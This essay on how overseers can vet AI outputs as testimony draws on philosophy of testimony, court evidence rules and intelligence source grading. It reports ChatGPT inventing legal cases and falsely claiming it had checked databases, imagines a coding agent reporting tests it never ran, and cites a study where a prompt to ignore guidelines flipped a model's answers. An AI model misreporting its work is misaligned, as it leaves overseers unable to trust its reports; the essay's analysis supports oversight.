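# AI Outputs as Testimony: How Overseers Can Vet What Models Tell Them

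## What testimony is and when it deserves belief

In philosophy, testimony is a statement offered as true, which may lead a hearer to believe it. The word covers more than evidence in court. Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, applies it to any act of telling, spoken or written, such as parents telling a child its birthday, a man on the street giving directions to a restaurant, or a teacher giving a lesson. Philosophers want to know when a hearer has a right to believe something based only on another person's word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology* calls this "arguably the fundamental question of social epistemology", the study of how people come to know things through one another.

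The question is also a practical one for people who supervise AI systems. An overseer is a person or institution that must decide whether to accept, check or reject what an AI system says or does. An engineer who reviews the changes an AI coding tool has made is an overseer, and so is a hospital that acts on a model's reading of a scan. Neither sees most of the system's work, so both depend heavily on its account of that work. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can testify, but its statements take the same form as a colleague's, and the overseer still has to decide how to treat them.

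### Knowing things because someone said so

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, quoted in Diller's *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (2010), complained that philosophers of knowledge write at length about perception, memory and reasoning but hardly at all about testimony. Yet "Jones told me", he observed, can be just as proper an answer to "How do you know that?" as "I saw it".

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) shows how much depends on knowing when testimony deserves belief. It begins with a list of things Hardwig believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Some of the evidence would be useless to him anyway. He never mastered first-year calculus, so he cannot read the books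 that support his belief in relativity.

Hardwig explains why such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to think that A has made the inquiry needed to get that evidence. Then B has good reasons to believe the claim. These reasons concern A and do not strengthen the case for the claim itself. Hardwig admits that some philosophers would still call them evidence, but thinks the label matters little, since B's reasons depend on A's either way. B may also rely on C, who relies on A, but someone at the end of the chain must have the actual evidence. Otherwise, there is no evidence for anyone in the chain to rely on.

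Science works this way too, and Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told him how the team ran the experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The physicists then split into five groups, went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. The experimenters could not have revised theory in the ways their result might require, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the apparatus.

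Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knows the result, and leaves the reader to choose. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without holding the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community as a whole knows it. He thinks particle physics differs from other fields only in degree. Most footnotes are appeals to authority, and scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the experiment is important and something about it looks suspicious.

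Hardwig concludes that a layperson should usually defer to an expert, and that someone who insists on working everything out alone will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Asking a second expert about the first is sensible, but it only adds another person to rely on. A layperson may still rationally refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter less among equals, who can test the argument and find the bias themselves. An overseer who cannot follow a system's work is, like the layperson, unable to test it this way, so questions about the source matter more to that overseer than to someone who could redo the work.

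### Whether trust needs evidence

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that people gain knowledge by being told things. Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018) says the dispute is about how and when they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the names of the two camps, reductionists and anti-reductionists, to a 1973 work by Coady. Reductionists treat believing a speaker as an inference from other evidence, so they require more of the hearer than anti-reductionists, who compare trusting a speaker to trusting one's eyes or memory.

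The classic reductionist is the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of Miracles* (1748), he argued that there is no built-in connection between a statement and the fact it describes. People trust witnesses because they have learned from experience that reports usually match the facts, and that people tend to have decent memories, some inclination to tell the truth, and a sense of shame when caught lying. Without that experience, Hume wrote, "we should never repose the least confidence in human testimony".

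Two of Hume's less obvious points about testimony are very useful to an overseer. The first is that how much we should believe a report depends on how consistently reports of that kind have proved true. The second is that the strangeness of a claim counts against it, so the same witness deserves less belief about a marvel than about the weather. Overseers could also still use his list of warning signs as a checklist. It includes witnesses who contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence.

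The modern reductionist rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states it, is that a hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable and no outstanding reason to think it false. The positive reasons cannot themselves ultimately rest on more testimony. The best argument for the rule is that dropping it seems to license gullibility. A reader who stumbled on an anonymous blog could believe whatever it said, provided nothing looked amiss. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, which seems to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt it, but believing it would be silly, because the finder has no idea how alien writing relates to alien facts, or even whether the marks mean what they would mean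 in English.

Coady objected that nobody could meet the reductionist's demand. To establish that people generally tell the truth, a hearer needs to check what Alice said, perhaps by asking Bill, then asking Carly whether Bill is honest, and so on until the inquiry either returns to Alice or never ends. Checking in person would not solve the problem, because no one has time to confirm enough of history, medicine and biology to show that testimony on those subjects is reliable.

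Many reductionists have responded by requiring less: a hearer needs evidence only about this speaker on this occasion. If a friend says she has a new puppy, one can go and look, and a few such checks build up a record that doesn't depend on anyone else's testimony. This avoids Coady's circle, but it has trouble explaining how small children learn from their parents, as they surely do, without having had a chance to check what their parents say. It also has trouble with the traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel. Tim Kenyon has replied that even the traveller has evidence from the context. That seems right in the hotel case, but it helps less when the hearer is unfamiliar with both the speaker and the context.

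Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, is the founding figure of the anti-reductionist side. In passages from 1764 that Diller reproduces, Reid held that nature has planted two matching principles in human beings. One is a propensity to speak the truth, so strong that even the greatest liars tell a hundred truths for every lie. The other is a disposition to believe what others say. Against Hume, he argued that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, and adults would be more trusting than children. Since children are in fact more trusting, he concluded that trust must come first and that experience teaches us where to withhold it.

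This is a persuasive account of where trust comes from. It does less to show that adults are right to keep trusting by default, and a reductionist could accept all of it as true of infants.

The American philosopher Tyler Burge has tried to supply the missing part. His Acceptance Principle, as stated in Graham (2018), *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, entitles a person to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge thinks the principle holds prior to any evidence about how honest people are. His reasoning is roughly that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and one may presume that a rational source presents things as true because they are true. Graham sets out this reasoning sympathetically and then raises three doubts about it. Still, anti-reductionists have a good point about parity. No one demands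 proof that eyesight is reliable before believing that it is raining, and it is not obvious why people should need such proof about testimony before believing someone who tells them so.

Their opponents reply mainly by pointing again to the blogger and the notebook. Some anti-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, therefore add that the hearer must stay alert for reasons to doubt, which makes the two camps' views very similar.

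### Sincerity, competence and the watchful hearer

In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) calls a right to believe any speaker without any assessment an "epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". If hearers must always be alert for signs of untrustworthiness, she argues, they are already assessing the speaker, and it would be clearer to say so. But she agrees with Coady that nobody can prove from scratch that testimony in general is reliable. In her view, a hearer needs only grounds for trusting this speaker about this statement.

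That requires a definition of trustworthiness, and Fricker's has two conditions. The speaker must be *sincere*, meaning that they believe the statement, and *competent*, meaning that if they sincerely asserted this claim on this occasion, it would be true. If a speaker asserts a claim and meets both conditions, the claim is true. The definition applies to single statements, so a habitual liar can be trustworthy about the time of day. It also distinguishes lying from honest error, which look identical from outside when they produce the same false statement.

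Fricker says that a hearer must be able to notice signs of trouble if there are any, but need not investigate the speaker. Much of this monitoring is unconscious. The hearer may assume that the speaker is sincere unless there are signs of deceit. The hearer may assume competence by default only on everyday matters where people are nearly always right, such as their own names, what they had for breakfast, or familiar objects in front of them. On anything harder, the hearer needs specific knowledge of what this speaker is good at and was in a position to find out.

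A speaker's record of true statements is one source of such knowledge, but Fricker prefers an explanation of why the speaker is saying this now. When a reliable friend reports seeing a flying saucer, the friend's record settles very little. The hearer has to decide whether the friend has gone mad, was tricked, is joking, or really saw one.

The most damaging objection comes from social psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports arguments by Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber that people are bad at telling when a particular statement is false. If knowledge from testimony required this skill, people would have far less of that knowledge than is usually supposed. Dan Sperber and others have argued on empirical grounds that hearers do better than this. Fricker's view can also partly withstand the objection, because her hearer draws on background knowledge as well as on the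 speaker's manner. Someone who knows that a salesman works on commission can doubt his claims without being good at reading faces. Monitoring looks weakest where it depends on tone and demeanour, and a written report from software has no demeanour to read.

Watchfulness alone cannot ensure that a hearer gains knowledge from testimony. Goldberg describes Wilma, who has known Fred for years as a reliable man. Fred tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day, and she believes him. In one version Fred knows this. In the other he makes it up, something he has never done before, and it happens to be true. Wilma behaves equally well in both versions, but only in the first does she seem to *know* where Barney was. Lackey's own theory accounts for such cases by requiring something of both hearer and speaker. The hearer needs enough evidence to make the trust reasonable, which can be fairly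 modest, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. This seems the most useful view for an overseer. Careful vetting, meaning the checks applied to a source and its claim before anyone relies on the claim, can make trust reasonable, but it cannot make an unreliable system reliable.

### Five claims from a coding agent

AI systems make claims of three kinds, and an overseer stands in a different position toward each.

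Some of an AI system's claims are about the world, such as what a drug does, what a court decided, or which programs depend on a certain file. These facts exist independently of the system, and other sources may have them. Other claims are about the work the system did, such as which documents it read, which tests it ran, and what it left alone. The system may be the only source of evidence for these claims unless something else kept a record. The remaining claims are about the system itself, such as how sure it is, why it chose one approach over another, or what it would do in some other situation. These are the hardest to check against anything other than the system's own statements.

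An invented case shows how the kinds mix in practice. A company asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software largely on its own, to repair a fault in one of its projects. The overseer is the engineer who must decide whether to release the repair. When the agent finishes, it reports five things:

1. It fixed the fault.
2. All 412 tests pass.
3. The fix follows a method in a paper, which it cites.
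4. It changed nothing outside the project.
5. No other component is affected.

Claims 1, 2 and 4 are about the work done, though claim 1 also implies that the fault is gone, which is a claim about the world. Claim 3 is about both, because what the paper contains is a fact about the world and whether the agent followed it is a fact about the work. Claim 5 is a sweeping claim about the world, since a single affected component anywhere would make it false. None of the five is strictly about the agent itself. The engineer would get claims about the agent by asking a follow-up question, such as how confident it is or why it picked that method.

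If Burge's principle extends to such a source at all, it would let the engineer believe the whole report unless there is reason to doubt it. Hume would want to know how accurate earlier reports had been on each kind of claim. An agent could have been right every time about test results but wrong one time in five about side effects, and an average of the two would mislead the engineer about both.

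Fricker's defaults don't cover coding agents, because they rest on common knowledge about people, who are nearly always right about simple, recent events in their own history and nearly always mean what they seem to mean. Claim 2 looks like her breakfast example, which is an event of this kind, and the engineer would readily accept it from a human colleague. But the agent might have run the wrong tests, misread the output, or written the sentence without running anything. Claim 5 could fail more innocently, if the agent never looked at the component that broke.

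The engineer can rerun the 412 tests and look up the paper. Checking that nothing else in the company's software is affected could take longer than the repair did, and an engineer who checked every claim that thoroughly would have little reason to use an agent. The engineer therefore has to decide which of the five claims they can reasonably believe without checking.

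## Deciding whether a model is a witness or an instrument

The way the engineer should check the agent's report depends partly on whether the agent is a witness or an instrument. People ask a witness how she knows what she reports and whether she saw it herself, and if she misled them, they blame her and trust her less afterwards. A thermometer's owner compares it with a better one instead of questioning it, and if it reads two degrees high, he corrects the scale and goes on using it.

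Either set of habits can go wrong with a language model. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Magnus recounts in *On trusting chatbots* that one of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real. It replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it could not consult. The lawyer had questioned the chatbot as if it were a witness, but its answer was no evidence that the cases existed.

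Treating the model as a thermometer also causes problems. Unlike a thermometer's reading, a model's answer varies with the topic, the wording and whatever came earlier in the conversation, so a good result on one test may be weak evidence that it will answer the next question well. An overseer who refused to question the model would also lose useful information. If the engineer asks the coding agent which tests it ran, the answer is at least a list to compare with the log.

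### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines cannot testify. They start from the widely held view that a machine cannot be morally responsible for what it does. They hold this view because they think responsibility only makes sense for beings that could feel remorse or suffer punishment, and nobody could tell whether a machine did either. They add that their argument works equally well if the view is held for any other reason.

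The other half of the argument comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that making a claim is an action the speaker must answer for. Someone who claims that an object is made wholly of copper is also committed to saying that it conducts electricity and is not aluminium, and owes reasons to anyone who disagrees. A two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of leaving, has not really claimed anything. If Brandom is right, and machines cannot answer for their actions, then machines make no claims.

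Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" reliably at red things. A listener can still infer that something red is nearby, just as one could from a photocell, but the parrot is only working as a measuring instrument. Sparrow and Flenady put AI outputs in the same class. In their view, people rarely notice this because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else relies on it. Whoever vouches for the machine stays responsible, and "the machine said so" is no defence if the claim is false.

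Sparrow and Flenady write that a machine's statements are not in themselves a reason for belief. But they accept that a person can watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track something, and form beliefs on that basis, even without a full explanation of how it works. So an overseer can still learn from a model, but cannot pass the blame to it.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay by TsviBT on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from how people discuss things in public. When people assert things, others keep track of how often they are right and on which subjects, so each speaker has a reputation to lose. Listeners can also ask for examples, ask what alternatives the speaker rejected, and watch the speaker's view change with further thought. According to the essay, text from a language model offers none of this, because nobody has staked a reputation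 on it and there is no thinker behind it to question.

The essay is mainly aimed at people who publish such text as if they had written it, and it is convincing against them. It fits the overseer's situation less well. An engineer who asks a coding agent a follow-up question will get an answer, often a useful one, and a company can record how often a model's claims turn out to be true. One commenter objected that the essay is plainly wrong to deny that models ever investigate anything.

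Another commenter offered a good way to tell when the missing speaker matters. Suppose one post gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves a well-known mathematical conjecture, and anyone can easily verify it. The post is worth just as much if a language model wrote it. A second post collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of abuses they witnessed, and it would be worthless if a model wrote it. The agent's statement that all 412 tests pass is like the number if the engineer can rerun the tests, but closer to the veterans' accounts if the engineer has only the agent's word.

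### Looser kinds of testimony

Most philosophical accounts of testimony require the testifier to be a person. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind this requirement. A testifier must intend to tell someone something, must be open to judgement as a rational and responsible agent, and must be the kind of thing that can betray our trust. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", but she allows that a passenger who learns that a machine is speaking has no less reason to believe the announcement.

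Freiman agrees that machines lack all three properties, and proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for what people learn from them anyway. It has three conditions:

1. The output states a proposition, or lets the hearer infer one.
2. An AI generated the content, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved.
3. Receiving it is, to some degree, like receiving testimony from a person.

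A chatbot gives AI-testimony when it looks up how many COVID-19 vaccine doses have been given worldwide and reports the figure. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction does not give AI-testimony, and neither does a phone that reads out a text message from the user's brother, because a person composed the words in both cases.

The second condition is useful to an overseer because it identifies sentences that no human thought of or approved. The third seems irrelevant to vetting, because how human a conversation feels has no bearing on whether a claim is true, and a false claim may do more harm when the conversation feels friendly. None of the conditions helps a hearer decide when to believe the machine. Freiman assigns responsibility for the truth of the output to the people and institutions behind the system, but leaves open how to divide it among them.

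Jennifer Lackey's work points to a more generous view of models as witnesses than she takes herself. She holds that hearers learn from a speaker's words and that the speaker's beliefs matter much less. In one of her best-known examples, a devout schoolteacher who rejects evolution teaches it accurately because she thinks her job is to present what the evidence supports. Her pupils gain knowledge from her even though she doesn't believe what she tells them. By this reasoning, a model's lack of beliefs should not matter much if its words are reliable.

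Lackey's definition of testimony, which Freiman quotes, includes communications that a hearer reasonably takes as conveying information, whatever the speaker intended. But she limits testimony to persons because persons have intentions, desires and motives. The teacher's case shows why someone might want that limit. Her words are reliable because she has a professional conscience, and her pupils could no longer rely on them if she lost it. An overseer who relies on a model's words needs to know what keeps them reliable in place of a conscience.

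In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for a system to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and those who deal with it must be able to sanction it. A model fresh from pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text, fails the first requirement. A model that developers have tuned for correctness may meet the first but fails the second, so Butlin and Viebahn conclude that it doesn't make assertions either. They do allow that a person can use an AI system to make a "proxy assertion", which is the person's own.

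A developer who retrains a model after a bad answer is doing much the same as the thermometer's owner, who corrects the scale without blaming the thermometer. So retraining doesn't seem to be a sanction, even though it makes badly rated answers less likely.

Some recent work sets the definition aside. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, argues that what matters for safety is what these systems do and how they affect people. It proposes basing trust on demonstrated competence, on whether others can test and refute the system's claims, and on good epistemic conduct. A Virginia Tech thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, but treats this strictly as a scientific model. This seems a sensible approach for overseers,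 who can ask an AI system the questions they would ask a witness, as long as they test its answers as they would an instrument's readings.

### Five ordinary ways to judge a source

Readers have habits for judging unfamiliar sources, whatever they think testimony is. Magnus examines five that people use to judge claims they find online and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them.

The most obvious reason to trust a claim is authority, meaning that it comes from an established source. Magnus thinks a chatbot could never be such a source, because it produces text without regard to whether it is true. Telling it to answer truthfully doesn't change this, since the instruction only adds words to the prompt.

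The next cue is style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people tend to pick up a field's language while learning its content. A language model can pick up the language without the content, so writing like an expert is no evidence that it knows the subject.

Checking whether a claim is plausible can expose an error, but it can't give overseers a reason to trust the claim. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, it named the three thinkers behind it as James, Popper and Lewis, which the thesis's name shows is wrong. But Magnus argues that sounding reasonable is no reason to believe a chatbot's claim, because its output doesn't show which claims are guesses.

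A reader can also test a source with questions whose answers the reader already knows. Magnus calls this calibration, though the word more often means the match between confidence and accuracy. The test works with people because an expert's knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. It is less reliable with ChatGPT, which could explain the well-known argument from inductive risk quite well but got the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis flatly wrong. Asking the easier questions first even made matters worse, because ChatGPT said it had no information when asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, but wrote several paragraphs about it after a discussion of inductive risk.

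The last habit is to consult several sources and believe only what more than one of them supports. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is hardly better than asking once, and that a reader who also consults traditional sources has little need of the chatbot. The second claim underrates chatbots, since confirming an answer often takes much less work than finding it.

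Magnus does not claim to have proved that nobody may trust a chatbot, and allows that other methods, or combinations of these, might succeed. Most of the argument depends on one premise about what a chatbot is.

### Whether a model has only words

The premise is that a chatbot has a model of discourse but no model of the world. Magnus compares the chatbot to a chess program that learned from game records mixed with gossip about chess players. The program might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer.

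Magnus discusses a well-known counterexample, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on records of Othello games and found good evidence that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training mixes Othello games with everything else, including Shakespeare, so any board inside it is "merely a virtual model inside its model of all of discourse".

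That reply is a large concession, because if training on text can produce a representation of a board, then we need to test how much of the world a model represents and how reliably it uses what it represents. Magnus's observations are also old. The thesis example dates from 2022 and 2023 and comes from ChatGPT 3.5, which answered from its training alone.

Many systems that overseers deal with in 2026 search the web, query databases, run code and read the results. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) describes the difference this makes. A model that answers from training alone inherits corrections that people made to its source texts, such as errors that historians caught long ago. Its answers can often be right as a result, but they can't reflect anything that has happened since training. A model that writes a program, runs it, sees a test fail and revises the code can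 be corrected while it works. Reynolds credits this ability to the whole arrangement of model, tools and checkers, and requires that the check be sufficiently independent and that the revision improve the output.

Reynolds also predicts that each such route will help only with tasks that need it. Access to records should help most where the model lacks them, and training on human preferences should make conversation smoother before it makes answers more accurate. Reynolds leaves these predictions for others to test, but they give an overseer a reason not to assume that a search tool makes a system reliable in general.

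Magnus's premise, then, is wrong about AI systems in 2026. It is closer to true of a model answering from memory, and a single system may both look information up and answer from memory in one reply. An AI legal assistant with access to a case database could now make the check that ChatGPT falsely reported making in 2023. But the sentence "I have checked the database" reads the same whether or not the assistant ran a search, so the lawyer needs a record of the search to tell the difference.

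### When the model describes itself

Search tools are little help with claims a model makes about itself, because no database records whether it is conscious or why it preferred one repair to another. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) sets two conditions for counting such a claim as evidence of what it reports. Under the *reference* condition, the "I" must refer to the system that produces the claim. Under the *causation* condition, the reported state must have helped produce the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining fails the causation condition. It carries no information about today's weather, however honest the speaker was.

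Šekrst tested two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published checkpoints (versions saved at various points in training). The study used a fixed set of 40 items, mostly about consciousness and inner life, to test 66 checkpoints and three later versions of OLMo 2 trained to act as assistants. It collected about 90,000 continuations and counted the relevant phrases in the training texts.

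Before assistant training, the "I" did not refer to the model. Only 62 of 42,500 continuations from the main Pythia model had a speaker describing itself as an AI, and all 62 were accidental. OLMo 2 produced such statements more often, but 74 percent of them came when the prompt was a story about a chatbot.

Assistant training made the model speak as an AI by default, but what it reported still depended heavily on the question. The finished OLMo 2 assistant answered each of these prompts 25 times:

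| Prompt | Denied being conscious | Affirmed it | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| The same question, with one word required and no hedging | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| An instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly | 6 | 19 | 0 |

When asked to write a diary entry as itself, the model described a human day 24 times out of 25. It spoke as an AI in 33.8 percent of answers, and removing the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak lowered that to 5.2 percent.

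The phrase counts show that the denials came from the example dialogues developers used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant. "As an AI language model" occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens, or word-sized pieces, in those dialogues. It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's training text, and it occurs 0.28 times per billion in a close stand-in for OLMo 2's much larger training text.

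Šekrst concludes that nobody has shown that these reports depend on any inner state they describe. They still might, but without such a demonstration, a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained affirmation.

A report passes Šekrst's standard only if it stays the same when the framing changes. If training installed the report's wording, the report must also change to match when researchers alter an independently identified internal state and keep the prompt fixed. Lindsey did something similar in 2025, planting known concepts in the internal activity of Claude Opus models. Under favourable conditions, the models' reports matched the planted concepts about 20 percent of the time, with almost no false positives. Šekrst tested models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial systems, so the exact numbers from those tests may not carry over.

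In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) objects to the way people single out a model's claims about its inner experience. Users argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and cite them as sources. In the philosopher Miranda Fricker's terms, they treat the chatbot as an informant, which they engage as a speaker, and not as a mere source of data. But when a model reports that it finds a problem interesting, the same users dismiss the statement as a pattern from its training data. Petruzella points out that the same is true of its statement that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. Many people also accept a model's denials of inner experience but explain away its affirmations.

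The two cases differ in an obvious way, which Petruzella presents as the strongest objection. Historians worked out the date of the battle by methods that others can check, and their work was included in the model's training data. The data also included descriptions of human feelings, but the model cannot learn about its own states from them. Petruzella replies that people accept one another's reports of pain without an external check, and that sceptics should specify what evidence about a machine would change their minds.

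The objection still looks strong enough to justify extra caution about self-reports, and Petruzella grants that it may justify some. But any doubts that training raises about a model's affirmations apply equally to its denials, a symmetry that Šekrst's results also support. Petruzella wrote the article with help from Claude Opus 4.5, whose self-report is its worked example, and acknowledges that the analysis is open to the same doubts as the report.

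Overseers mostly need more ordinary self-reports, such as how sure the agent is that the fault is gone. People already take these reports seriously, as Petruzella notes, and later events can show whether the reports were right. Šekrst's framing test is easy to apply to them. The engineer could ask neutrally whether the agent ran every test, then ask again in a copy of the session, adding a hint that a colleague doubts it. Because training rewards answers that please people, a changed answer would suggest that the agent was following the hint. An unchanged answer would prove much less, since a model can repeat a falsehood consistently.

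### How courts handle machine evidence

American courts have separate rules for different kinds of sources, and machine output does not fit neatly under either the hearsay rule or the rule for expert testimony. The hearsay rule generally keeps out statements made outside the courtroom, because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made them. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods.

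In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that some machine outputs raise questions of credibility much as human witnesses do, since errors in design, input or operation can make them false in ways a jury cannot see. Lawyers cannot cross-examine a machine, so Roth proposed other safeguards, such as letting the opposing side examine and test the software before trial.

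The committee that drafts federal evidence rules has taken a related view, treating the problem as one of reliability, like the problem with expert witnesses. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". Rule 702 already covers an expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion. It does not clearly cover a witness who runs a facial-recognition system without knowing how it works and presents the match.

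Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by holding such evidence to the same standard as expert testimony. The first version, which the committee published in August 2025, exempted simple scientific instruments, according to Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom*. Most commenters found its term "machine-generated" too broad. Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Critics feared that the rule would let in AI evidence without an expert, but Roth replied that courts can already admit it that way. A submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) objected to making readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit machines.

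The committee's 2026 redraft relies more on people. The party offering the evidence must provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though the court may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The other side must also receive fair notice. Courts would thus validate the system as an instrument, and lawyers would cross-examine the expert about it.

None of this is law yet. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the advisory committee recommended no action in May 2026 and that its parent committee sent the proposal back for further study in June. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was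 more than three years from taking effect.

### Who stands behind the claim

The dispute over whether model outputs are testimony changes an overseer's duties less than one might expect. An overseer who treats the model as a witness cannot judge its character, so they have to check how often its claims of this kind have proved true, as they would when validating an instrument. That track record goes out of date when the developer changes the model, as Magnus and Petruzella both point out. Confident wording is not evidence for a claim on either view. Anyone who wants to contest the claim later will also need to know that it came from an AI system and what that system did.

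On every view, a person is also responsible once somebody acts on the claim. For Sparrow and Flenady, a model's output is not testimony until a person vouches for it. Freiman traces responsibility to people and institutions, and what Butlin and Viebahn call a proxy assertion is made on a human's behalf. Even a philosopher who accepted models as full testifiers would have little reason to disagree, since a hospital that acts on a human expert's word is still responsible for the treatment.

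That person should be named, because responsibility that belongs to a whole department is easy to lose. They also need the time and access to check, and the authority to refuse to sign. Sparrow and Flenady warn that institutions may hold people responsible for machine claims they had no means of verifying, which is unjust and does nothing to catch errors. Sometimes the honest course is to sign only for what has been checked. An engineer who has rerun the tests but has not looked beyond the project can release the repair with a note that the tests pass and that nobody has checked the company's other components.

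## Grading the source and the claim separately

The engineer's note shows colleagues which claims somebody has checked, but not how often the agent has been right before. Anyone deciding whether to rely on claim 5 would want to know both. Intelligence services have long recorded the two together using the Admiralty Code, which gives each incoming report a letter for the reliability of its source and a numeral for the credibility of its content. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code* traces the system, which NATO still uses, to Britain's Director of Naval Intelligence in 1939.

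### How the Admiralty Code works

The letter is a source grade, meaning a recorded rating of a source's reliability, separate from the rating of any single claim. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, reproduces the definitions from NATO's January 2003 standard, which come to this:

| Letter | Label | What the rater knows about the source |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | It is tried and trusted |
| B | Usually reliable | It has succeeded before, but some doubt remains in a particular case |
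| C | Fairly reliable | The service has used it occasionally and has some confidence in it |
| D | Not usually reliable | It has proved unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | It has proved unworthy of any confidence |
| F | Cannot be judged | The service has never used it |

To choose the numeral, the rater compares the report with other information about the target, the person or group that the service is watching:

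| Numeral | Label | How the report compares with other information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | It certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
| 2 | Probably true | Its independence is uncertain, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | It lacks confirmation, but does not conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | It tends to conflict with that behaviour |
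| 5 | Improbable | It contradicts earlier information, or conflicts sharply with that behaviour |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | There is nothing to compare it with |

The two grades then go with the report to an analyst, who often had no part in the rating and must decide how much to rely on the report. A probably true report from a usually reliable source is graded B2, while a report from the same source that nobody can compare with other information is graded B6.

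F and 6 mean that the rater has no basis for judging, not that the source or claim is the worst on its scale. A new source therefore gets an F even if its first report is excellent, while a known liar gets an E.

Under the standard, raters judge the letter and the numeral independently because, as Hume's points about testimony show, a witness with a good record can still report a marvel. Elizabeth Fricker's reliable friend who reports a flying saucer would be an A5. Either the trusted source has made a mistake or the existing picture is wrong, and both possibilities are worth checking. An E1 report comes from a source with a terrible record, but a different source also supports it. The reader can probably use the claim, but only because of the other source. A single blended score might put A5 and E1 at the same middling level, leaving the reader unsure what to check next.

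The definitions also have faults. C mixes how often a service has used a source with how good the source is, so a source that was right both times anyone consulted it has no obvious letter. A report can get a 1 because a second source supports it, even if both sources are poor. A correct report that a target has abruptly changed its behaviour may get a 5 because it contradicts what the service believed. Overseers who borrow the code should therefore read a 5 as "conflicts with what we thought", which is a weaker claim than "false".

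### Giving reasons for the grade

A two-character grade has no room for reasons. Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires American intelligence agencies to give some in words. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets policy for those agencies, issued the directive, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* dates it to 22 January 2015. It covers finished analysis that an agency sends to outside readers, and it requires a numbered citation wherever a judgement depends on a source.

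Each citation needs a source descriptor, a brief account of whatever makes that one source more or less credible. The directive's glossary lists factors that a descriptor may include:

- the source's access to what it reports, and its expertise
- its motivation and possible bias
- possible denial and deception, meaning that someone may have hidden facts or planted false ones
- whether anyone has validated the source
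- the accuracy, completeness and age of the information, and technical details of its collection

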